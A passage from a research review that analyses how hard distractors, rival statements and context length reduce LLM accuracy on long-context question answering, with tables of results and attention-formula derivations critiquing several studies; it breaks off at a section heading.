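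Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained both types from scratch on the same text, at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the two performed about equally on average. Letting the decoder-only models read their input in both directions during tuning improved them substantially, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result. On texts longer than those in training, the encoder-decoders' word predictions worsened more gradually. But the two types had different training objectives, and the encoder-decoders learned to predict only half as many tokens. The researchers didn't test distractors.

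The closest match comes from *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), which presents Ettin, a set of paired encoder-only and decoder-only models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same size, layers and training data. They differ only in reading direction and training objective. The encoder learns to fill in masked words, and the decoder learns to predict the next word.

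The encoders were better at classification and search, and the decoders were better at most text generation tasks. On MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Training the decoders on another 50 billion tokens with bidirectional attention and masked words did not close this gap. If the same is true of question answering, results from changing the mask late in training, as Huang and colleagues did, may understate what a model could gain from reading in both directions from the start.

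No published study appears to have tested these pairs with distractors or conflicting passages. Researchers could fine-tune both models in a pair on the same multiple-choice questions, then compare their accuracy with the evidence alone to their accuracy with neutral filler, hard distractors and rival statements, each at several positions. If the encoder lost less accuracy to hard distractors at every size, that would be good evidence that bidirectional models are harder to distract. If it lost more accuracy to hard distractors but less to rival statements, under a clear rule for which statement is correct, the result would favour Shaier and colleagues' explanation. The researchers would also have to measure the share of attention on the evidence in both models, since reading direction could change the answers without changing that share.

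Even this comparison would not rule out the training objective as a cause. Researchers can't simply train both models to predict the next word, because a model with fully bidirectional attention could read that word in its input instead of predicting it.

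## A small share of misleading passages in a 128,000-token context

If accuracy depends only on the share of attention left on the evidence, we should be able to predict how accuracy falls as hard distractors replace harmless text. Gao and colleagues derived such a prediction from the softmax formula and compared it with results from contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They found that the first hard distractors usually cause most of the drop in accuracy.

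### Replacing harmless text with hard distractors

The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, a set of short factual questions about more and less famous subjects. Each context contained the evidence passage and enough distractors of 100 to 150 tokens to fill a fixed length, or about 1,000 passages at 128,000 tokens, all in random order. Some distractors were hard, and the rest were either "easy" (neutral filler) or random Wikipedia passages. Gao and colleagues raised the share of hard distractors from 0 to 100% at six context lengths, with 200 questions per setting.

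GPT-4o-mini graded the answers using the evidence passage and the reference answer. The researchers chose a model judge because string matching had rejected 36 correct answers out of 200 on HotpotQA. When they checked 400 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found 17 correct answers that it had marked wrong. They don't report how many wrong answers it accepted.

These are the percentage scores on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with filler as the harmless text:

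| Model | 0% hard | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 100% | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

The drop ratio is the part of the total loss that occurs by the time 10% of the distractors are hard:

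drop ratio = (A(0%) − A(10%)) / (A(0%) − A(100%))

If every hard distractor lowered accuracy by the same amount, the ratio would be 0.1. Gao and colleagues report a ratio of 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on this set in their text, but that is the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracies in their appendix give 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B. Across the four models and four question sets with filler, the ratio ranges from 0.22 to 1.02.

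The largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, had the two lowest ratios. On PopQA it lost 4 of its 18 points in the first 10%, and another 6.5 between 10% and 20%. Its decline is still front-loaded, but much less so than in the smaller models. None of the four is a current frontier model, so it's unclear how steep the decline would be for those.

In a 128,000-token context, 10% means about 100 hard passages, and even 1% means about ten. The first ten lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score by 20.5 points, nearly two thirds of its total loss, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by only 1.5 points.

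With random Wikipedia passages in place of filler, most ratios are again far above 0.1, but some are meaningless. On HotpotQA, the ratio is 5.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and −4 for Qwen3-Next-80B, because accuracy was about the same with random passages as with hard ones, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% with filler, 49.0% with random passages and 48.0% with hard distractors. Random passages also caused most of the drop in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA, where it scored 81.0% with filler, 42.5% with random passages and 32.5% with only hard distractors. So in a context this long, a passage can lower accuracy even if it isn't on the topic of the question.

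Part of the plateau may have nothing to do with attention. A model can answer some of these questions from memory, and its accuracy won't fall below that share however little it uses the evidence. Gao and colleagues don't report scores without context, but GPT-3.5-Turbo got more than half of Liu and colleagues' Natural Questions items right without any passages. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 62% among hard distractors could therefore be fairly close to what it would score from memory alone.

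### Why the first hard distractors take the most attention

The prediction starts from the average attention score of each kind of text. Let Δe be the average score of the evidence tokens minus that of the easy distractor tokens, and Δh the average score of the evidence tokens minus that of the hard ones. Let *L* be the total length of the distractors divided by the length of the evidence, and *p* the hard share. If we divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the evidence's contribution, attention on the evidence is

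α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

a = L · exp(−Δe)

b = L · exp(−Δh)

where *c* stands for the question and the instructions. The denominator is D(p) = 1 + a + c + p(b − a), a straight line in *p*. Hard distractors score closer to the evidence than easy ones do, so *b* is larger than *a* and the line rises. The first two derivatives of α = 1/D are then

α′(p) = −(b − a) / D(p)²

α″(p) = 2(b − a)² / D(p)³

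The first derivative is always negative and the second is always positive, so attention on the evidence keeps falling as hard distractors replace easy ones, but more and more slowly. Each replacement adds the same amount to the denominator, and that amount has less effect as the denominator grows.

Gao and colleagues use the distractor length in place of *L*, reasoning that the evidence is short by comparison. This makes *a* and *b* too large by a factor of about 125, the number of tokens in the evidence. The curve still falls and flattens in the same way because *b*/*a* is unchanged, but its attention values are far too low.

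How much of the loss comes early depends on *b*/*a*. From the formula for α, the first 10% accounts for 0.1 · D(1)/D(0.1) of the total fall in attention. When *a* and *b* are much larger than 1 and *c* is negligible, this share simplifies to r/(r + 9), where *r* is *b*/*a*. If hard and easy distractors scored the same (*r* = 1), the share would be 0.1, as in a linear decline. It reaches one half when a hard token weighs nine times as much as an easy one (*r* = 9).

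The paper illustrates this with an evidence score of 9, a hard distractor score of 8 and an easy distractor score of 1. With 100 distractors, each treated as a single token, attention on the evidence is:

| Hard distractors out of 100 | Attention on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

With no hard distractors, the evidence contributes exp(9), or about 8,103, and the 100 easy distractors contribute 272 in total. Ten hard distractors add about 29,810, which reduces the evidence's share of attention from about 0.97 to 0.21. Gao and colleagues call this a 76% drop, but they mean 76 percentage points.

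### The scores inside Llama

Gao and colleagues tested whether real scores differ this much in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. They measured only retrieval heads, the 1–2% of heads that most strongly link the question to the evidence. For each setting, they used 50 questions to pick the heads and the other 150 to measure the scores. In the 8B model, the evidence scored 7 to 10 points above the filler and 2 to 3 points above the hard distractors. On average, the hard distractors scored 5.83 points above the filler, so a hard token adds about 340 times as much to the denominator as a filler token. In the 1B model, the average gap between hard distractors and filler was 6.52 points.

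An evidence token still gets 7 to 20 times as much attention weight as an average token in a hard distractor, but the hard distractors get more weight in total because there are so many of them.

The gap between filler and hard distractors shrank from 8.0 at a hard share of 1% to 4.1 at 90%. Gao and colleagues argue that this strengthens the effect, since the first hard distractors have the greatest advantage over the filler. But the evidence's margin over the hard distractors varied by only about one point, so most of the drop must come from a smaller margin between the evidence and the filler.

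If we put margins of 8.5 and 2.5 into the exact formula, with a distractor length 1,024 times that of the evidence and no allowance for the question and instructions, we get a rough prediction to compare with the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions:

| Hard share | Predicted attention on the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 87.0% |
| 1% | 0.49 | 85.5% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 72.5% |
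| 100% | 0.01 | 62.0% |

Attention and accuracy both fall early and then flatten, but not in proportion. The first 1% of hard distractors removes two fifths of the predicted attention on the evidence and hardly affects accuracy. Between 10% and 100%, predicted attention falls to about a ninth of its value at 10%, while accuracy drops by 10.5 points. Perhaps the model answers correctly when attention on the evidence is above a threshold that differs between questions. That would be compatible with the claim that the evidence's share of attention determines the answer, but the claim would be harder to test because almost any falling accuracy curve would fit it.

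Gao and colleagues also don't compare attention on the questions that the model got right with attention on those it got wrong.

### Sharpening attention

Gao and colleagues divided all attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B by a temperature τ below 1 before applying softmax, and accuracy fell at every hard share. Lowering τ widens the differences between scores and so favours the text with the highest ones, which could help if the problem is that softmax leaves too much weight on the distractors. With the margins from the last table, lowering τ from 1 to 0.9 would raise the evidence's share of attention from 0.10 to 0.13 at a hard share of 10%.

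They explain that the model learned its weights with a temperature of 1, so a different temperature disturbs its other computations. This is plausible, since they don't mention limiting the change to the retrieval heads. The failure therefore counts only weakly against the claim about the evidence's share. A better test would sharpen attention only in the retrieval heads, or train the model with the lower temperature from the start.

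### Removing distractors

A search system can also filter its results before the model reads them. Filtering reduces misleading content but also shortens the context, so Gao and colleagues ran two experiments to separate these effects. Each experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on all four question sets.

In the first, they shortened the context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens in two ways. In one series they started with mostly hard distractors and removed only those, and in the other they started with mostly random passages and removed only those.

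| Context length | Hard share when removing hard passages | Hard share when removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 110,000 | 76% | 24% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 69,000 | 62% | 38% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

As the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series. Removing hard passages worked clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when the hard share was 3%. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from a shorter context, and that removing hard distractors helps only when almost none remain. But the series that removed hard passages went straight from 44% to 3%, skipping most of the range in which their other results show the steepest change. It therefore can't show how much a filter would help if it reduced the hard share to 10% or 20%.

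In the series that removed random passages, the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. If random passages score as low as filler, the formula predicts that attention on the evidence would stay at about 0.05. Accuracy rose, however, so either random passages score much higher than filler, which the published measurements don't cover, or a shorter context helps in some way that the formula leaves out.

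The second experiment kept the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80% while the context shrank from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens. Accuracy rose along similar curves in all three cases. Because the share stayed constant, shortening the context removed four fifths of the hard passages along with everything else, and the formula predicts that attention on the evidence will rise about fivefold for that reason alone. The gain is therefore not quite the pure effect of length that Gao and colleagues describe.

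The main results allow a cleaner comparison between a 128,000-token context with 10% hard passages and a 32,000-token context with 40%, since each contains about 100 hard passages. When the rest of the context is filler, the predicted attention on the evidence is almost identical. Yet Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.5 to 13.5 points lower in the longer context on all four question sets, both with filler and with random passages. With 200 questions per setting, the smallest differences could be due to chance, but all eight are in the same direction. The evidence's predicted share of attention does not explain why the extra harmless text lowered scores.

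Gao and colleagues recommend that people who build search systems keep misleading passages out from the start rather than try to filter them later. This may be difficult, because Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages that better search systems return are more distracting.

### The highest score among many distractors

The formula underestimates the harm from random text, perhaps because it uses averages. A random passage usually scores low, but among a thousand, a few may score high by chance. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) base their explanation on these few high-scoring passages.

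If distractor scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of *N* scores grows roughly as √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.7 for 1,000 distractors and 4.8 for 100,000. Adding distractors doesn't strengthen the evidence, so its advantage would have to grow at the same rate to keep it ahead. This growth is slow, since a hundred times as many distractors raise the highest score by only about 1.1 standard deviations.

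To turn this into a limit on accuracy, Ghaffari and colleagues make three further assumptions:

- There is one piece of evidence, and its score never exceeds a fixed value γ.
- The model needs at least a share ρ of its attention on the evidence.
- If the evidence gets less than that, the model is right with a probability of at most a₀, for example by guessing.

A single distractor can push the evidence down to ρ if its score reaches

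b = γ + τ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

The probability that one distractor stays below *b* is Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the probability that all *N* do is that number to the power *N*. Accuracy can therefore be no higher than

a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)ᴺ

Suppose the evidence scores 4 standard deviations above the average distractor, and the model guesses among four options whenever the evidence gets less than half of the attention. Accuracy can then be at most 98% with 1,000 distractors, 80% with 10,000 and 28% with 100,000. It may be lower, because many weak distractors can together take attention from the evidence even when none of them stands out.

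The theorem is about the effective number of distractors, meaning those with a realistic chance of scoring close to the evidence. A thousand repetitions of a sentence about grass may add almost nothing to this number. But the researchers give no method for counting effective distractors in a real context, which makes the theory hard to refute. Whether accuracy stays level or falls as the context grows, the result could be explained by assuming that the effective number was small or large, respectively.

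### Checking the assumptions about scores

Ghaffari and colleagues tested their assumptions on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt contained one sentence with a secret code and 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences, and they ran ten trials for each number of distractors. For every attention head, they added up the attention on each distractor sentence, took the logarithm and put the resulting scores on a common scale. Gemma's scores were not normally distributed, and with 100 distractors neither model's scores were independent.

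They nevertheless consider √(2 ln N) a useful guide to the highest score. The last column in this table gives the average maximum of *N* independent draws from a normal distribution, which is lower than √(2 ln N) when *N* is small:

| Distractors | √(2 ln N) | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | Average for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.80 | 4.18 | 2.63 | 2.25 |
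| 100 | 3.04 | 3.02 | 2.96 | 2.51 |

Five of the six measured values are close to √(2 ln N), but all six are well above what normally distributed scores would produce, so the agreement with the formula is partly a coincidence. High scores were more common than the theory assumes, which would make distractors more dangerous if the theory is otherwise correct. Even so, Gemma found the code in all 30 trials, and it also found the code among 400 generic sentences in a separate test without attention measurements.

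### Tests of the models' answers

In a test with a larger model, GPT-4o, Ghaffari and colleagues placed a fact in 100 to 1,000 sentences of prose from a novel, along with several similarly worded decoys that gave other values. The model had to work out from the story which value the question was about. It answered correctly in all ten trials with 100 sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. All of its wrong answers were decoy values.

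Ten trials per condition are too few to establish a decline. If the number of sentences made no difference and six of the 40 trials failed at random, all six failures would be in the longer contexts about one time in six. The researchers also fitted their formula to the results and got 0.78 for a₀, the accuracy when the evidence gets too little attention. It's hard to see how a model could still be right 78% of the time once it could no longer use the only passage with the answer.

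The secret-code task gave more dramatic results. With 50 distractor sentences in every prompt, the researchers varied how many had exactly the same wording as the evidence but a different code. Each result comes from 15 trials with Gemma-3-4B:

| Decoys with the same wording | Accuracy | Random choice among the matching sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
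| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The accuracy curve resembles the one from Gao and colleagues, with a steep fall followed by a plateau. But these decoys are rival statements, and nothing in the prompt identifies the true one, so a reader could only guess. The last column shows that guessing would produce much the same curve, so the experiment can't show that the decoys drew attention away from the evidence. When the distractors were instead hard in the strict sense, giving a code with another label such as "backup code", Gemma was right every time.

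In another experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues kept the context at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens and changed only the type of distractor. A typical question asks for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character from *A Song of Ice and Fire*. When the distractors were notes on unrelated objects, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. When every distractor named another character's castle in identical wording, Claude scored 88.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 96.7%. When those other characters shared the surname Baratheon, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 scored 98.3%.

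Similar sentence structure appeared to do more harm than similar names. Only Claude's fall in accuracy was statistically significant, and it amounts to four wrong answers in 36 valid responses. There were so few valid responses because over a third of the calls to the model had failed. The models may also have already known the answers from the novels. Whenever GPT-4.1 made a mistake, it still cited the correct record, so its mistakes don't look like failures to attend to the evidence, although the researchers didn't measure attention in this test.

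### Keeping only the passages that match the question

If the number of competing passages is the problem, giving the model only a few passages should help, as long as they include the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on 100 HotpotQA questions and contexts of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. They used a keyword search to select the 16 paragraphs that best matched each question, then compared the model's answers from those paragraphs with its answers from the full context.

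Up to 32,000 tokens, selecting paragraphs made no clear difference, and the model's exact-match score on the full context stayed between 65% and 68%. At 512,000 tokens, the model scored 57% with all of the roughly 3,700 paragraphs and 59% with the selected 16. The search had missed some of the evidence for 21 of the 100 questions. On the other 79, the model scored 70.9% with the selection and 59.5% with the full context. When the researchers kept 192 paragraphs so that the search would miss less evidence, the overall score rose to 64%. The 7-point advantage over the full context is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 14.

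They interpret this as support for their theory, since having fewer distractors should lower the highest distractor score. However, the theorem assumes that the remaining distractors are random draws, whereas the keyword search keeps the paragraphs most similar to the question. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of search to find their hard distractors. If attention scores rise with this similarity, the search removes thousands of low-scoring paragraphs and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so the highest distractor score may hardly change. The improvement would then have the same unexplained cause as the gain Gao and colleagues saw when they removed only random passages.

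## Whether length or competing text causes the loss

If removing random passages helps, a long context may do harm whatever it contains. Two studies give opposite answers. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, hid all the added text from their models and still measured large losses. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that 32,000 tokens of neutral filler cost a small model almost nothing, while statements worded like the evidence cost it most of its accuracy. (This is Yinuo Liu, not the Liu of *Lost in the Middle*.)

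### Added text that the model can't see

Du and colleagues split short problems into two parts and put the added text between them. They used four tasks:

- VarSum, which lists the values of 50 variables and then asks for the sum of three
- GSM8K, which gives a maths problem with worked steps and then asks a specific question
- MMLU, which describes an exam problem and then lists four options
- HumanEval, which defines a function and then asks the model to write its code

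The added text was either essays by the programmer Paul Graham or whitespace. In a third version, the researchers set the mask so that no token could attend to the added ones. The position numbers kept counting through the hidden text, so the second part of the problem was still as far from the first as before. The table gives accuracy in percent without added text, then the change in percentage points with 30,000 added tokens:

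| Model and task | Nothing added | Essays | Whitespace | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, VarSum | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 |
| Mistral-7B, VarSum | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 |
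| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 |

Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Mistral's GSM8K score with nothing added ranged from 64.2% to 70.6% across experiments, so differences of a few points mean little.

They argue that the models had not simply failed to find the problem, because Llama recited 97% of MMLU problems word for word when asked, with or without 30,000 tokens of essays. But recitation was a separate test, and a model that can copy a text on request may still not use it when it answers directly. "Perfect retrieval" is also too strong a description of some of the results, since Mistral's recitation score on MMLU fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens.

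One printed example does show a failure after successful retrieval. In the problem, x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, and 25,000 spaces separate these facts from the question. The model writes that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later it writes that it doesn't have the value of x2.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model, but only with whitespace. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, and Gemini gained 6.2 on GSM8K. But Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its responses may have failed to name an option.

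Their remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the copy. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER. The new prompt removes both the distracting text and the extra length, so the gains don't show which of them lowered the scores. Mistral also gained 5.6 points when no text had been added.

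### Why hidden text is a poor control for length

Hidden tokens can't take attention away from the evidence, so if only the evidence's share of attention mattered, hiding them should have restored the models' accuracy. But the hidden text could still have reduced that share, because the attention score between two tokens in these models depends partly on the distance between them. A token in an ordinary long document has visible neighbours at every distance, while in Du and colleagues' version it has some close by, others 30,000 positions away, and none in between. Liu points out that models never encounter such gaps in training.

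The table above supports this objection. On GSM8K, Llama lost more accuracy with hidden text than with visible essays. Removing a distraction shouldn't make a model worse, so hiding the text probably lowers accuracy by itself.

Liu tested the objection by leaving the same filler visible. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to look up a code in a context of 32,000 tokens. With three kinds of neutral filler, its accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 when the filler was visible and 0.48 to 0.54 when it was hidden. Hiding the filler lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B much less, which suggests that the effect of such a gap depends on the model.

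The original finding replicates. On 1,000 MMLU questions, 30,000 hidden tokens lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B by 11 to 18 points. Liu disputes only that length caused the drop.

Whitespace is also a poor control. On MMLU with about 4,000 added tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with hidden text and 36.0% with whitespace, compared with 59.1% with nothing added. Thousands of consecutive spaces are probably an unusual input for a model. This weakens another of Du and colleagues' tests, in which they removed the gap between the two parts of the problem by putting the whitespace before both. Llama still lost 7 to 20 points, but the whitespace could have caused the loss rather than the length.

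Their essay results are harder to dismiss. Essays are visible text with no bearing on an exam problem, and adding 30,000 tokens of them lowered both models' MMLU scores by at least 20 points. Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only up to 4,000 tokens and accepts that length may harm reasoning. So visible neutral text did almost no harm when the model had to look up a code, but it may do considerable harm when the model has to reason about a problem it read much earlier.

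### Changing the content at a fixed length

In Liu's lookup task, the evidence is a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The context ends with a question about the river's code and the words "The secret code of the river is", which the model has to complete. Liu placed the evidence at random depths and filled the rest of the context with one of two things:

- neutral filler, consisting of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence
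- competing statements with the same wording as the evidence, each about one of 51 nouns picked at random

To measure the damage, Liu compared *p*, the probability that the model gives to the correct code in the filled context, with the probability it gives when the context contains only the evidence:

loss = ln(p_short / p)

Loss is measured in nats, and a loss of 1 nat means the probability has fallen to about 37% of its original value. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a median loss of 0.004 nats with random numbers as filler, 1.20 with the same filler hidden, and 4.76 with competing statements, which means the probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in the last case. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, accuracy with competing statements was only 0.11 to 0.21.

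Liu tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With neutral filler, four of them kept an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, but three of those four were tested on at most 4,000 tokens of it. The evidence that length alone does little harm up to 32,000 tokens therefore comes from one model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats at only 2,048 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 0.91.

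### Rival codes with no rule for choosing

Because Liu picked the nouns at random, some competing statements also gave a code for the river. These rival statements caused most of the loss. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models lost an average of 0.02 to 0.34 nats without a rival and 1.38 to 3.24 nats with at least one. The loss was 9 to 110 times larger in contexts with one or more rivals, though the abstract attributes this increase to a single rival.

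The task provides no rule for deciding which of the river's codes is correct. With *n* rivals, a reader who can't tell them apart can do no better than give all *n* + 1 codes the same probability, which costs ln(*n* + 1) nats. The table compares this with the measured loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens:

| Rival statements | Measured loss | Loss from equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
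| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | at least 1.95 |

At this length, an ideal reader would also suffer about half of the loss. At 32,768 tokens, the context contained 50.5 rival codes on average, so an ideal reader would lose about 3.9 nats, most of the 4.76 that the model lost. The match isn't exact, because the model was right more often than the 2% or so expected from a random choice among that many codes. Perhaps the position of the evidence helped it identify the right one. Ghaffari and colleagues' secret-code test had the same flaw.

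Statements about other nouns did little harm. Contexts without rivals were full of such statements, and accuracy was still 0.97 to 1.00. But most of these contexts must have been very short. Nearly half of the 512-token contexts had no rival, while the 2,048-token contexts averaged 3.2 rivals, which would leave only about one in 25 without any. At 4,096 tokens and above, every context had at least one. Liu acknowledges that the experiment can't show how statements about other nouns affect accuracy in longer contexts.

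### Attention as a predictor of the loss

For each model, Liu picked the eight attention heads that put the most attention on the evidence in the short context. On each trial, *a* is the average attention these heads put on the evidence at the last token before the answer. It fell from 0.51–0.77 in the short contexts to 0.17–0.31 among competing statements.

Liu then fitted a straight line to the loss, using either ln(1/*a*) or the logarithm of the context length as the predictor. The table shows how much of the variance in loss each accounts for, over 126,473 trials with contexts of 512 to 2,048 tokens:

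| Model | Trials | Explained by attention | Explained by length | Slope for attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 35% | 3% | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 58% | 5% | 2.22 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 41% | 7% | 1.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 35% | 2% | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 45% | 8% | 2.75 |

From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, and length explained 2% and 3%.

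If the probability of the correct code fell in proportion to the attention on the evidence, the slope would be 1, but it was higher in every model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A threshold like this could also explain the accuracy curve that Gao and colleagues found for Llama.

This result is the most direct support so far for the claim that the evidence's share of attention determines the answer, because it links the two on individual trials. But the support is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the strong relationship depends on the rivals. In contexts without rivals, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, though losses there were small, so there was little to explain. A reader who looked equally at every statement about the river would also produce a strong relationship. With *n* rivals, both its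 attention on the evidence and the probability of the correct code would be 1/(*n* + 1) of their values without rivals.

The comparison with length isn't quite fair either, because a predictor that varies less can explain less, and length varied only fourfold within each set of trials.

Liu also didn't change the attention to see whether the loss would change too, so the experiment shows that attention predicts the loss, not that it causes it. A model may attend less to the evidence because it has already selected a rival code. The results can't show whether models with broader attention handle contradictions better, because there was no rule for resolving the contradictions and the losses aren't comparable between models that split the codes into different numbers of tokens.

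### Natural passages at a fixed length

Real distractors rarely repeat the evidence word for word. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tests Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B on SQuAD questions, each with 20 Wikipedia snippets of 50 words. One snippet contains the answer, and the other 19 are the top keyword search results that don't contain it. A second version replaces 15 of those 19 with snippets from far down the search results, which keeps the length almost the same.

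| Model | Evidence alone | With 19 hard distractors | With 4 hard and 15 distant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 |

The figures are F1 scores. The replacement recovered just under a quarter of the loss in both models, so competing content matters at a fixed length. The remaining loss could come from the amount of text or from the four hard distractors that stayed in, since the first few tend to lower scores the most. A test with 19 distant passages and no hard ones would have separated these two causes.

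The effect also depends on snippet length. With 80-word snippets, the replacement did not improve Qwen's exact-match score. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets make it clearer which passage has the answer. But there was also little to recover, because the 19 hard distractors had lowered the score by only 1.5 points, from 31.0% to 29.5%, compared with 29.5 points for 50-word snippets.

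### Larger models

*Context Rot* (2025), a report from the retrieval company Chroma, tests 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its main test, a model has to answer a question by finding one sentence in a long collection of essays or research papers. One question is about the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The researchers checked that nothing else in the collection answered the question, so the context contained no competing statements.

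Performance still declined as the context grew, and faster when the evidence was worded less like the question. The distractor test used evidence that was highly similar to the question and added sentences such as one about a tip from a college *professor*. One such sentence lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with context length. Length and competing text therefore seem to worsen each other's effects.

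Neither length nor competing text explains why all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which kept its length and topic the same. Chroma had expected the evidence to stand out more in coherent essays and offers no explanation for the opposite result.

The report also includes a test on chat histories. Models answered 306 questions with either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant 300, and every model did better with the short version. The full histories contain unrelated chat as well as some passages that seem relevant, so the test doesn't show whether length or competing text causes the loss. Some of the gap comes from caution. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, answered that the dates it needed weren't in a history that did contain them.

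Newer models may lose less accuracy when facts are surrounded by other text. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested models on BABILong, which scatters simple facts about people and objects through the text of old books. Arjmandi kept all the facts and cut the surrounding text until a quarter of the context was left. Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 27.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 32.5% to 42.9% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 stayed at about 73%, and GPT-5.5 rose only from 93.3% to 95.0%, which could be chance.

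These contexts had at most 32,000 tokens, and a quarter of the questions had no surrounding text to cut, so the averages understate the effect on the longest contexts. Opus got over a quarter of the questions wrong, although Arjmandi describes it as being at its ceiling. The surrounding text evidently did not make those questions difficult.

Cutting irrelevant text didn't always help. When Sonnet 4.6 had to reproduce one of several replies to identical requests in a long conversation, removing the unrelated turns lowered its score by 11 points.

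### Reconciling the lookup task with the filtering results

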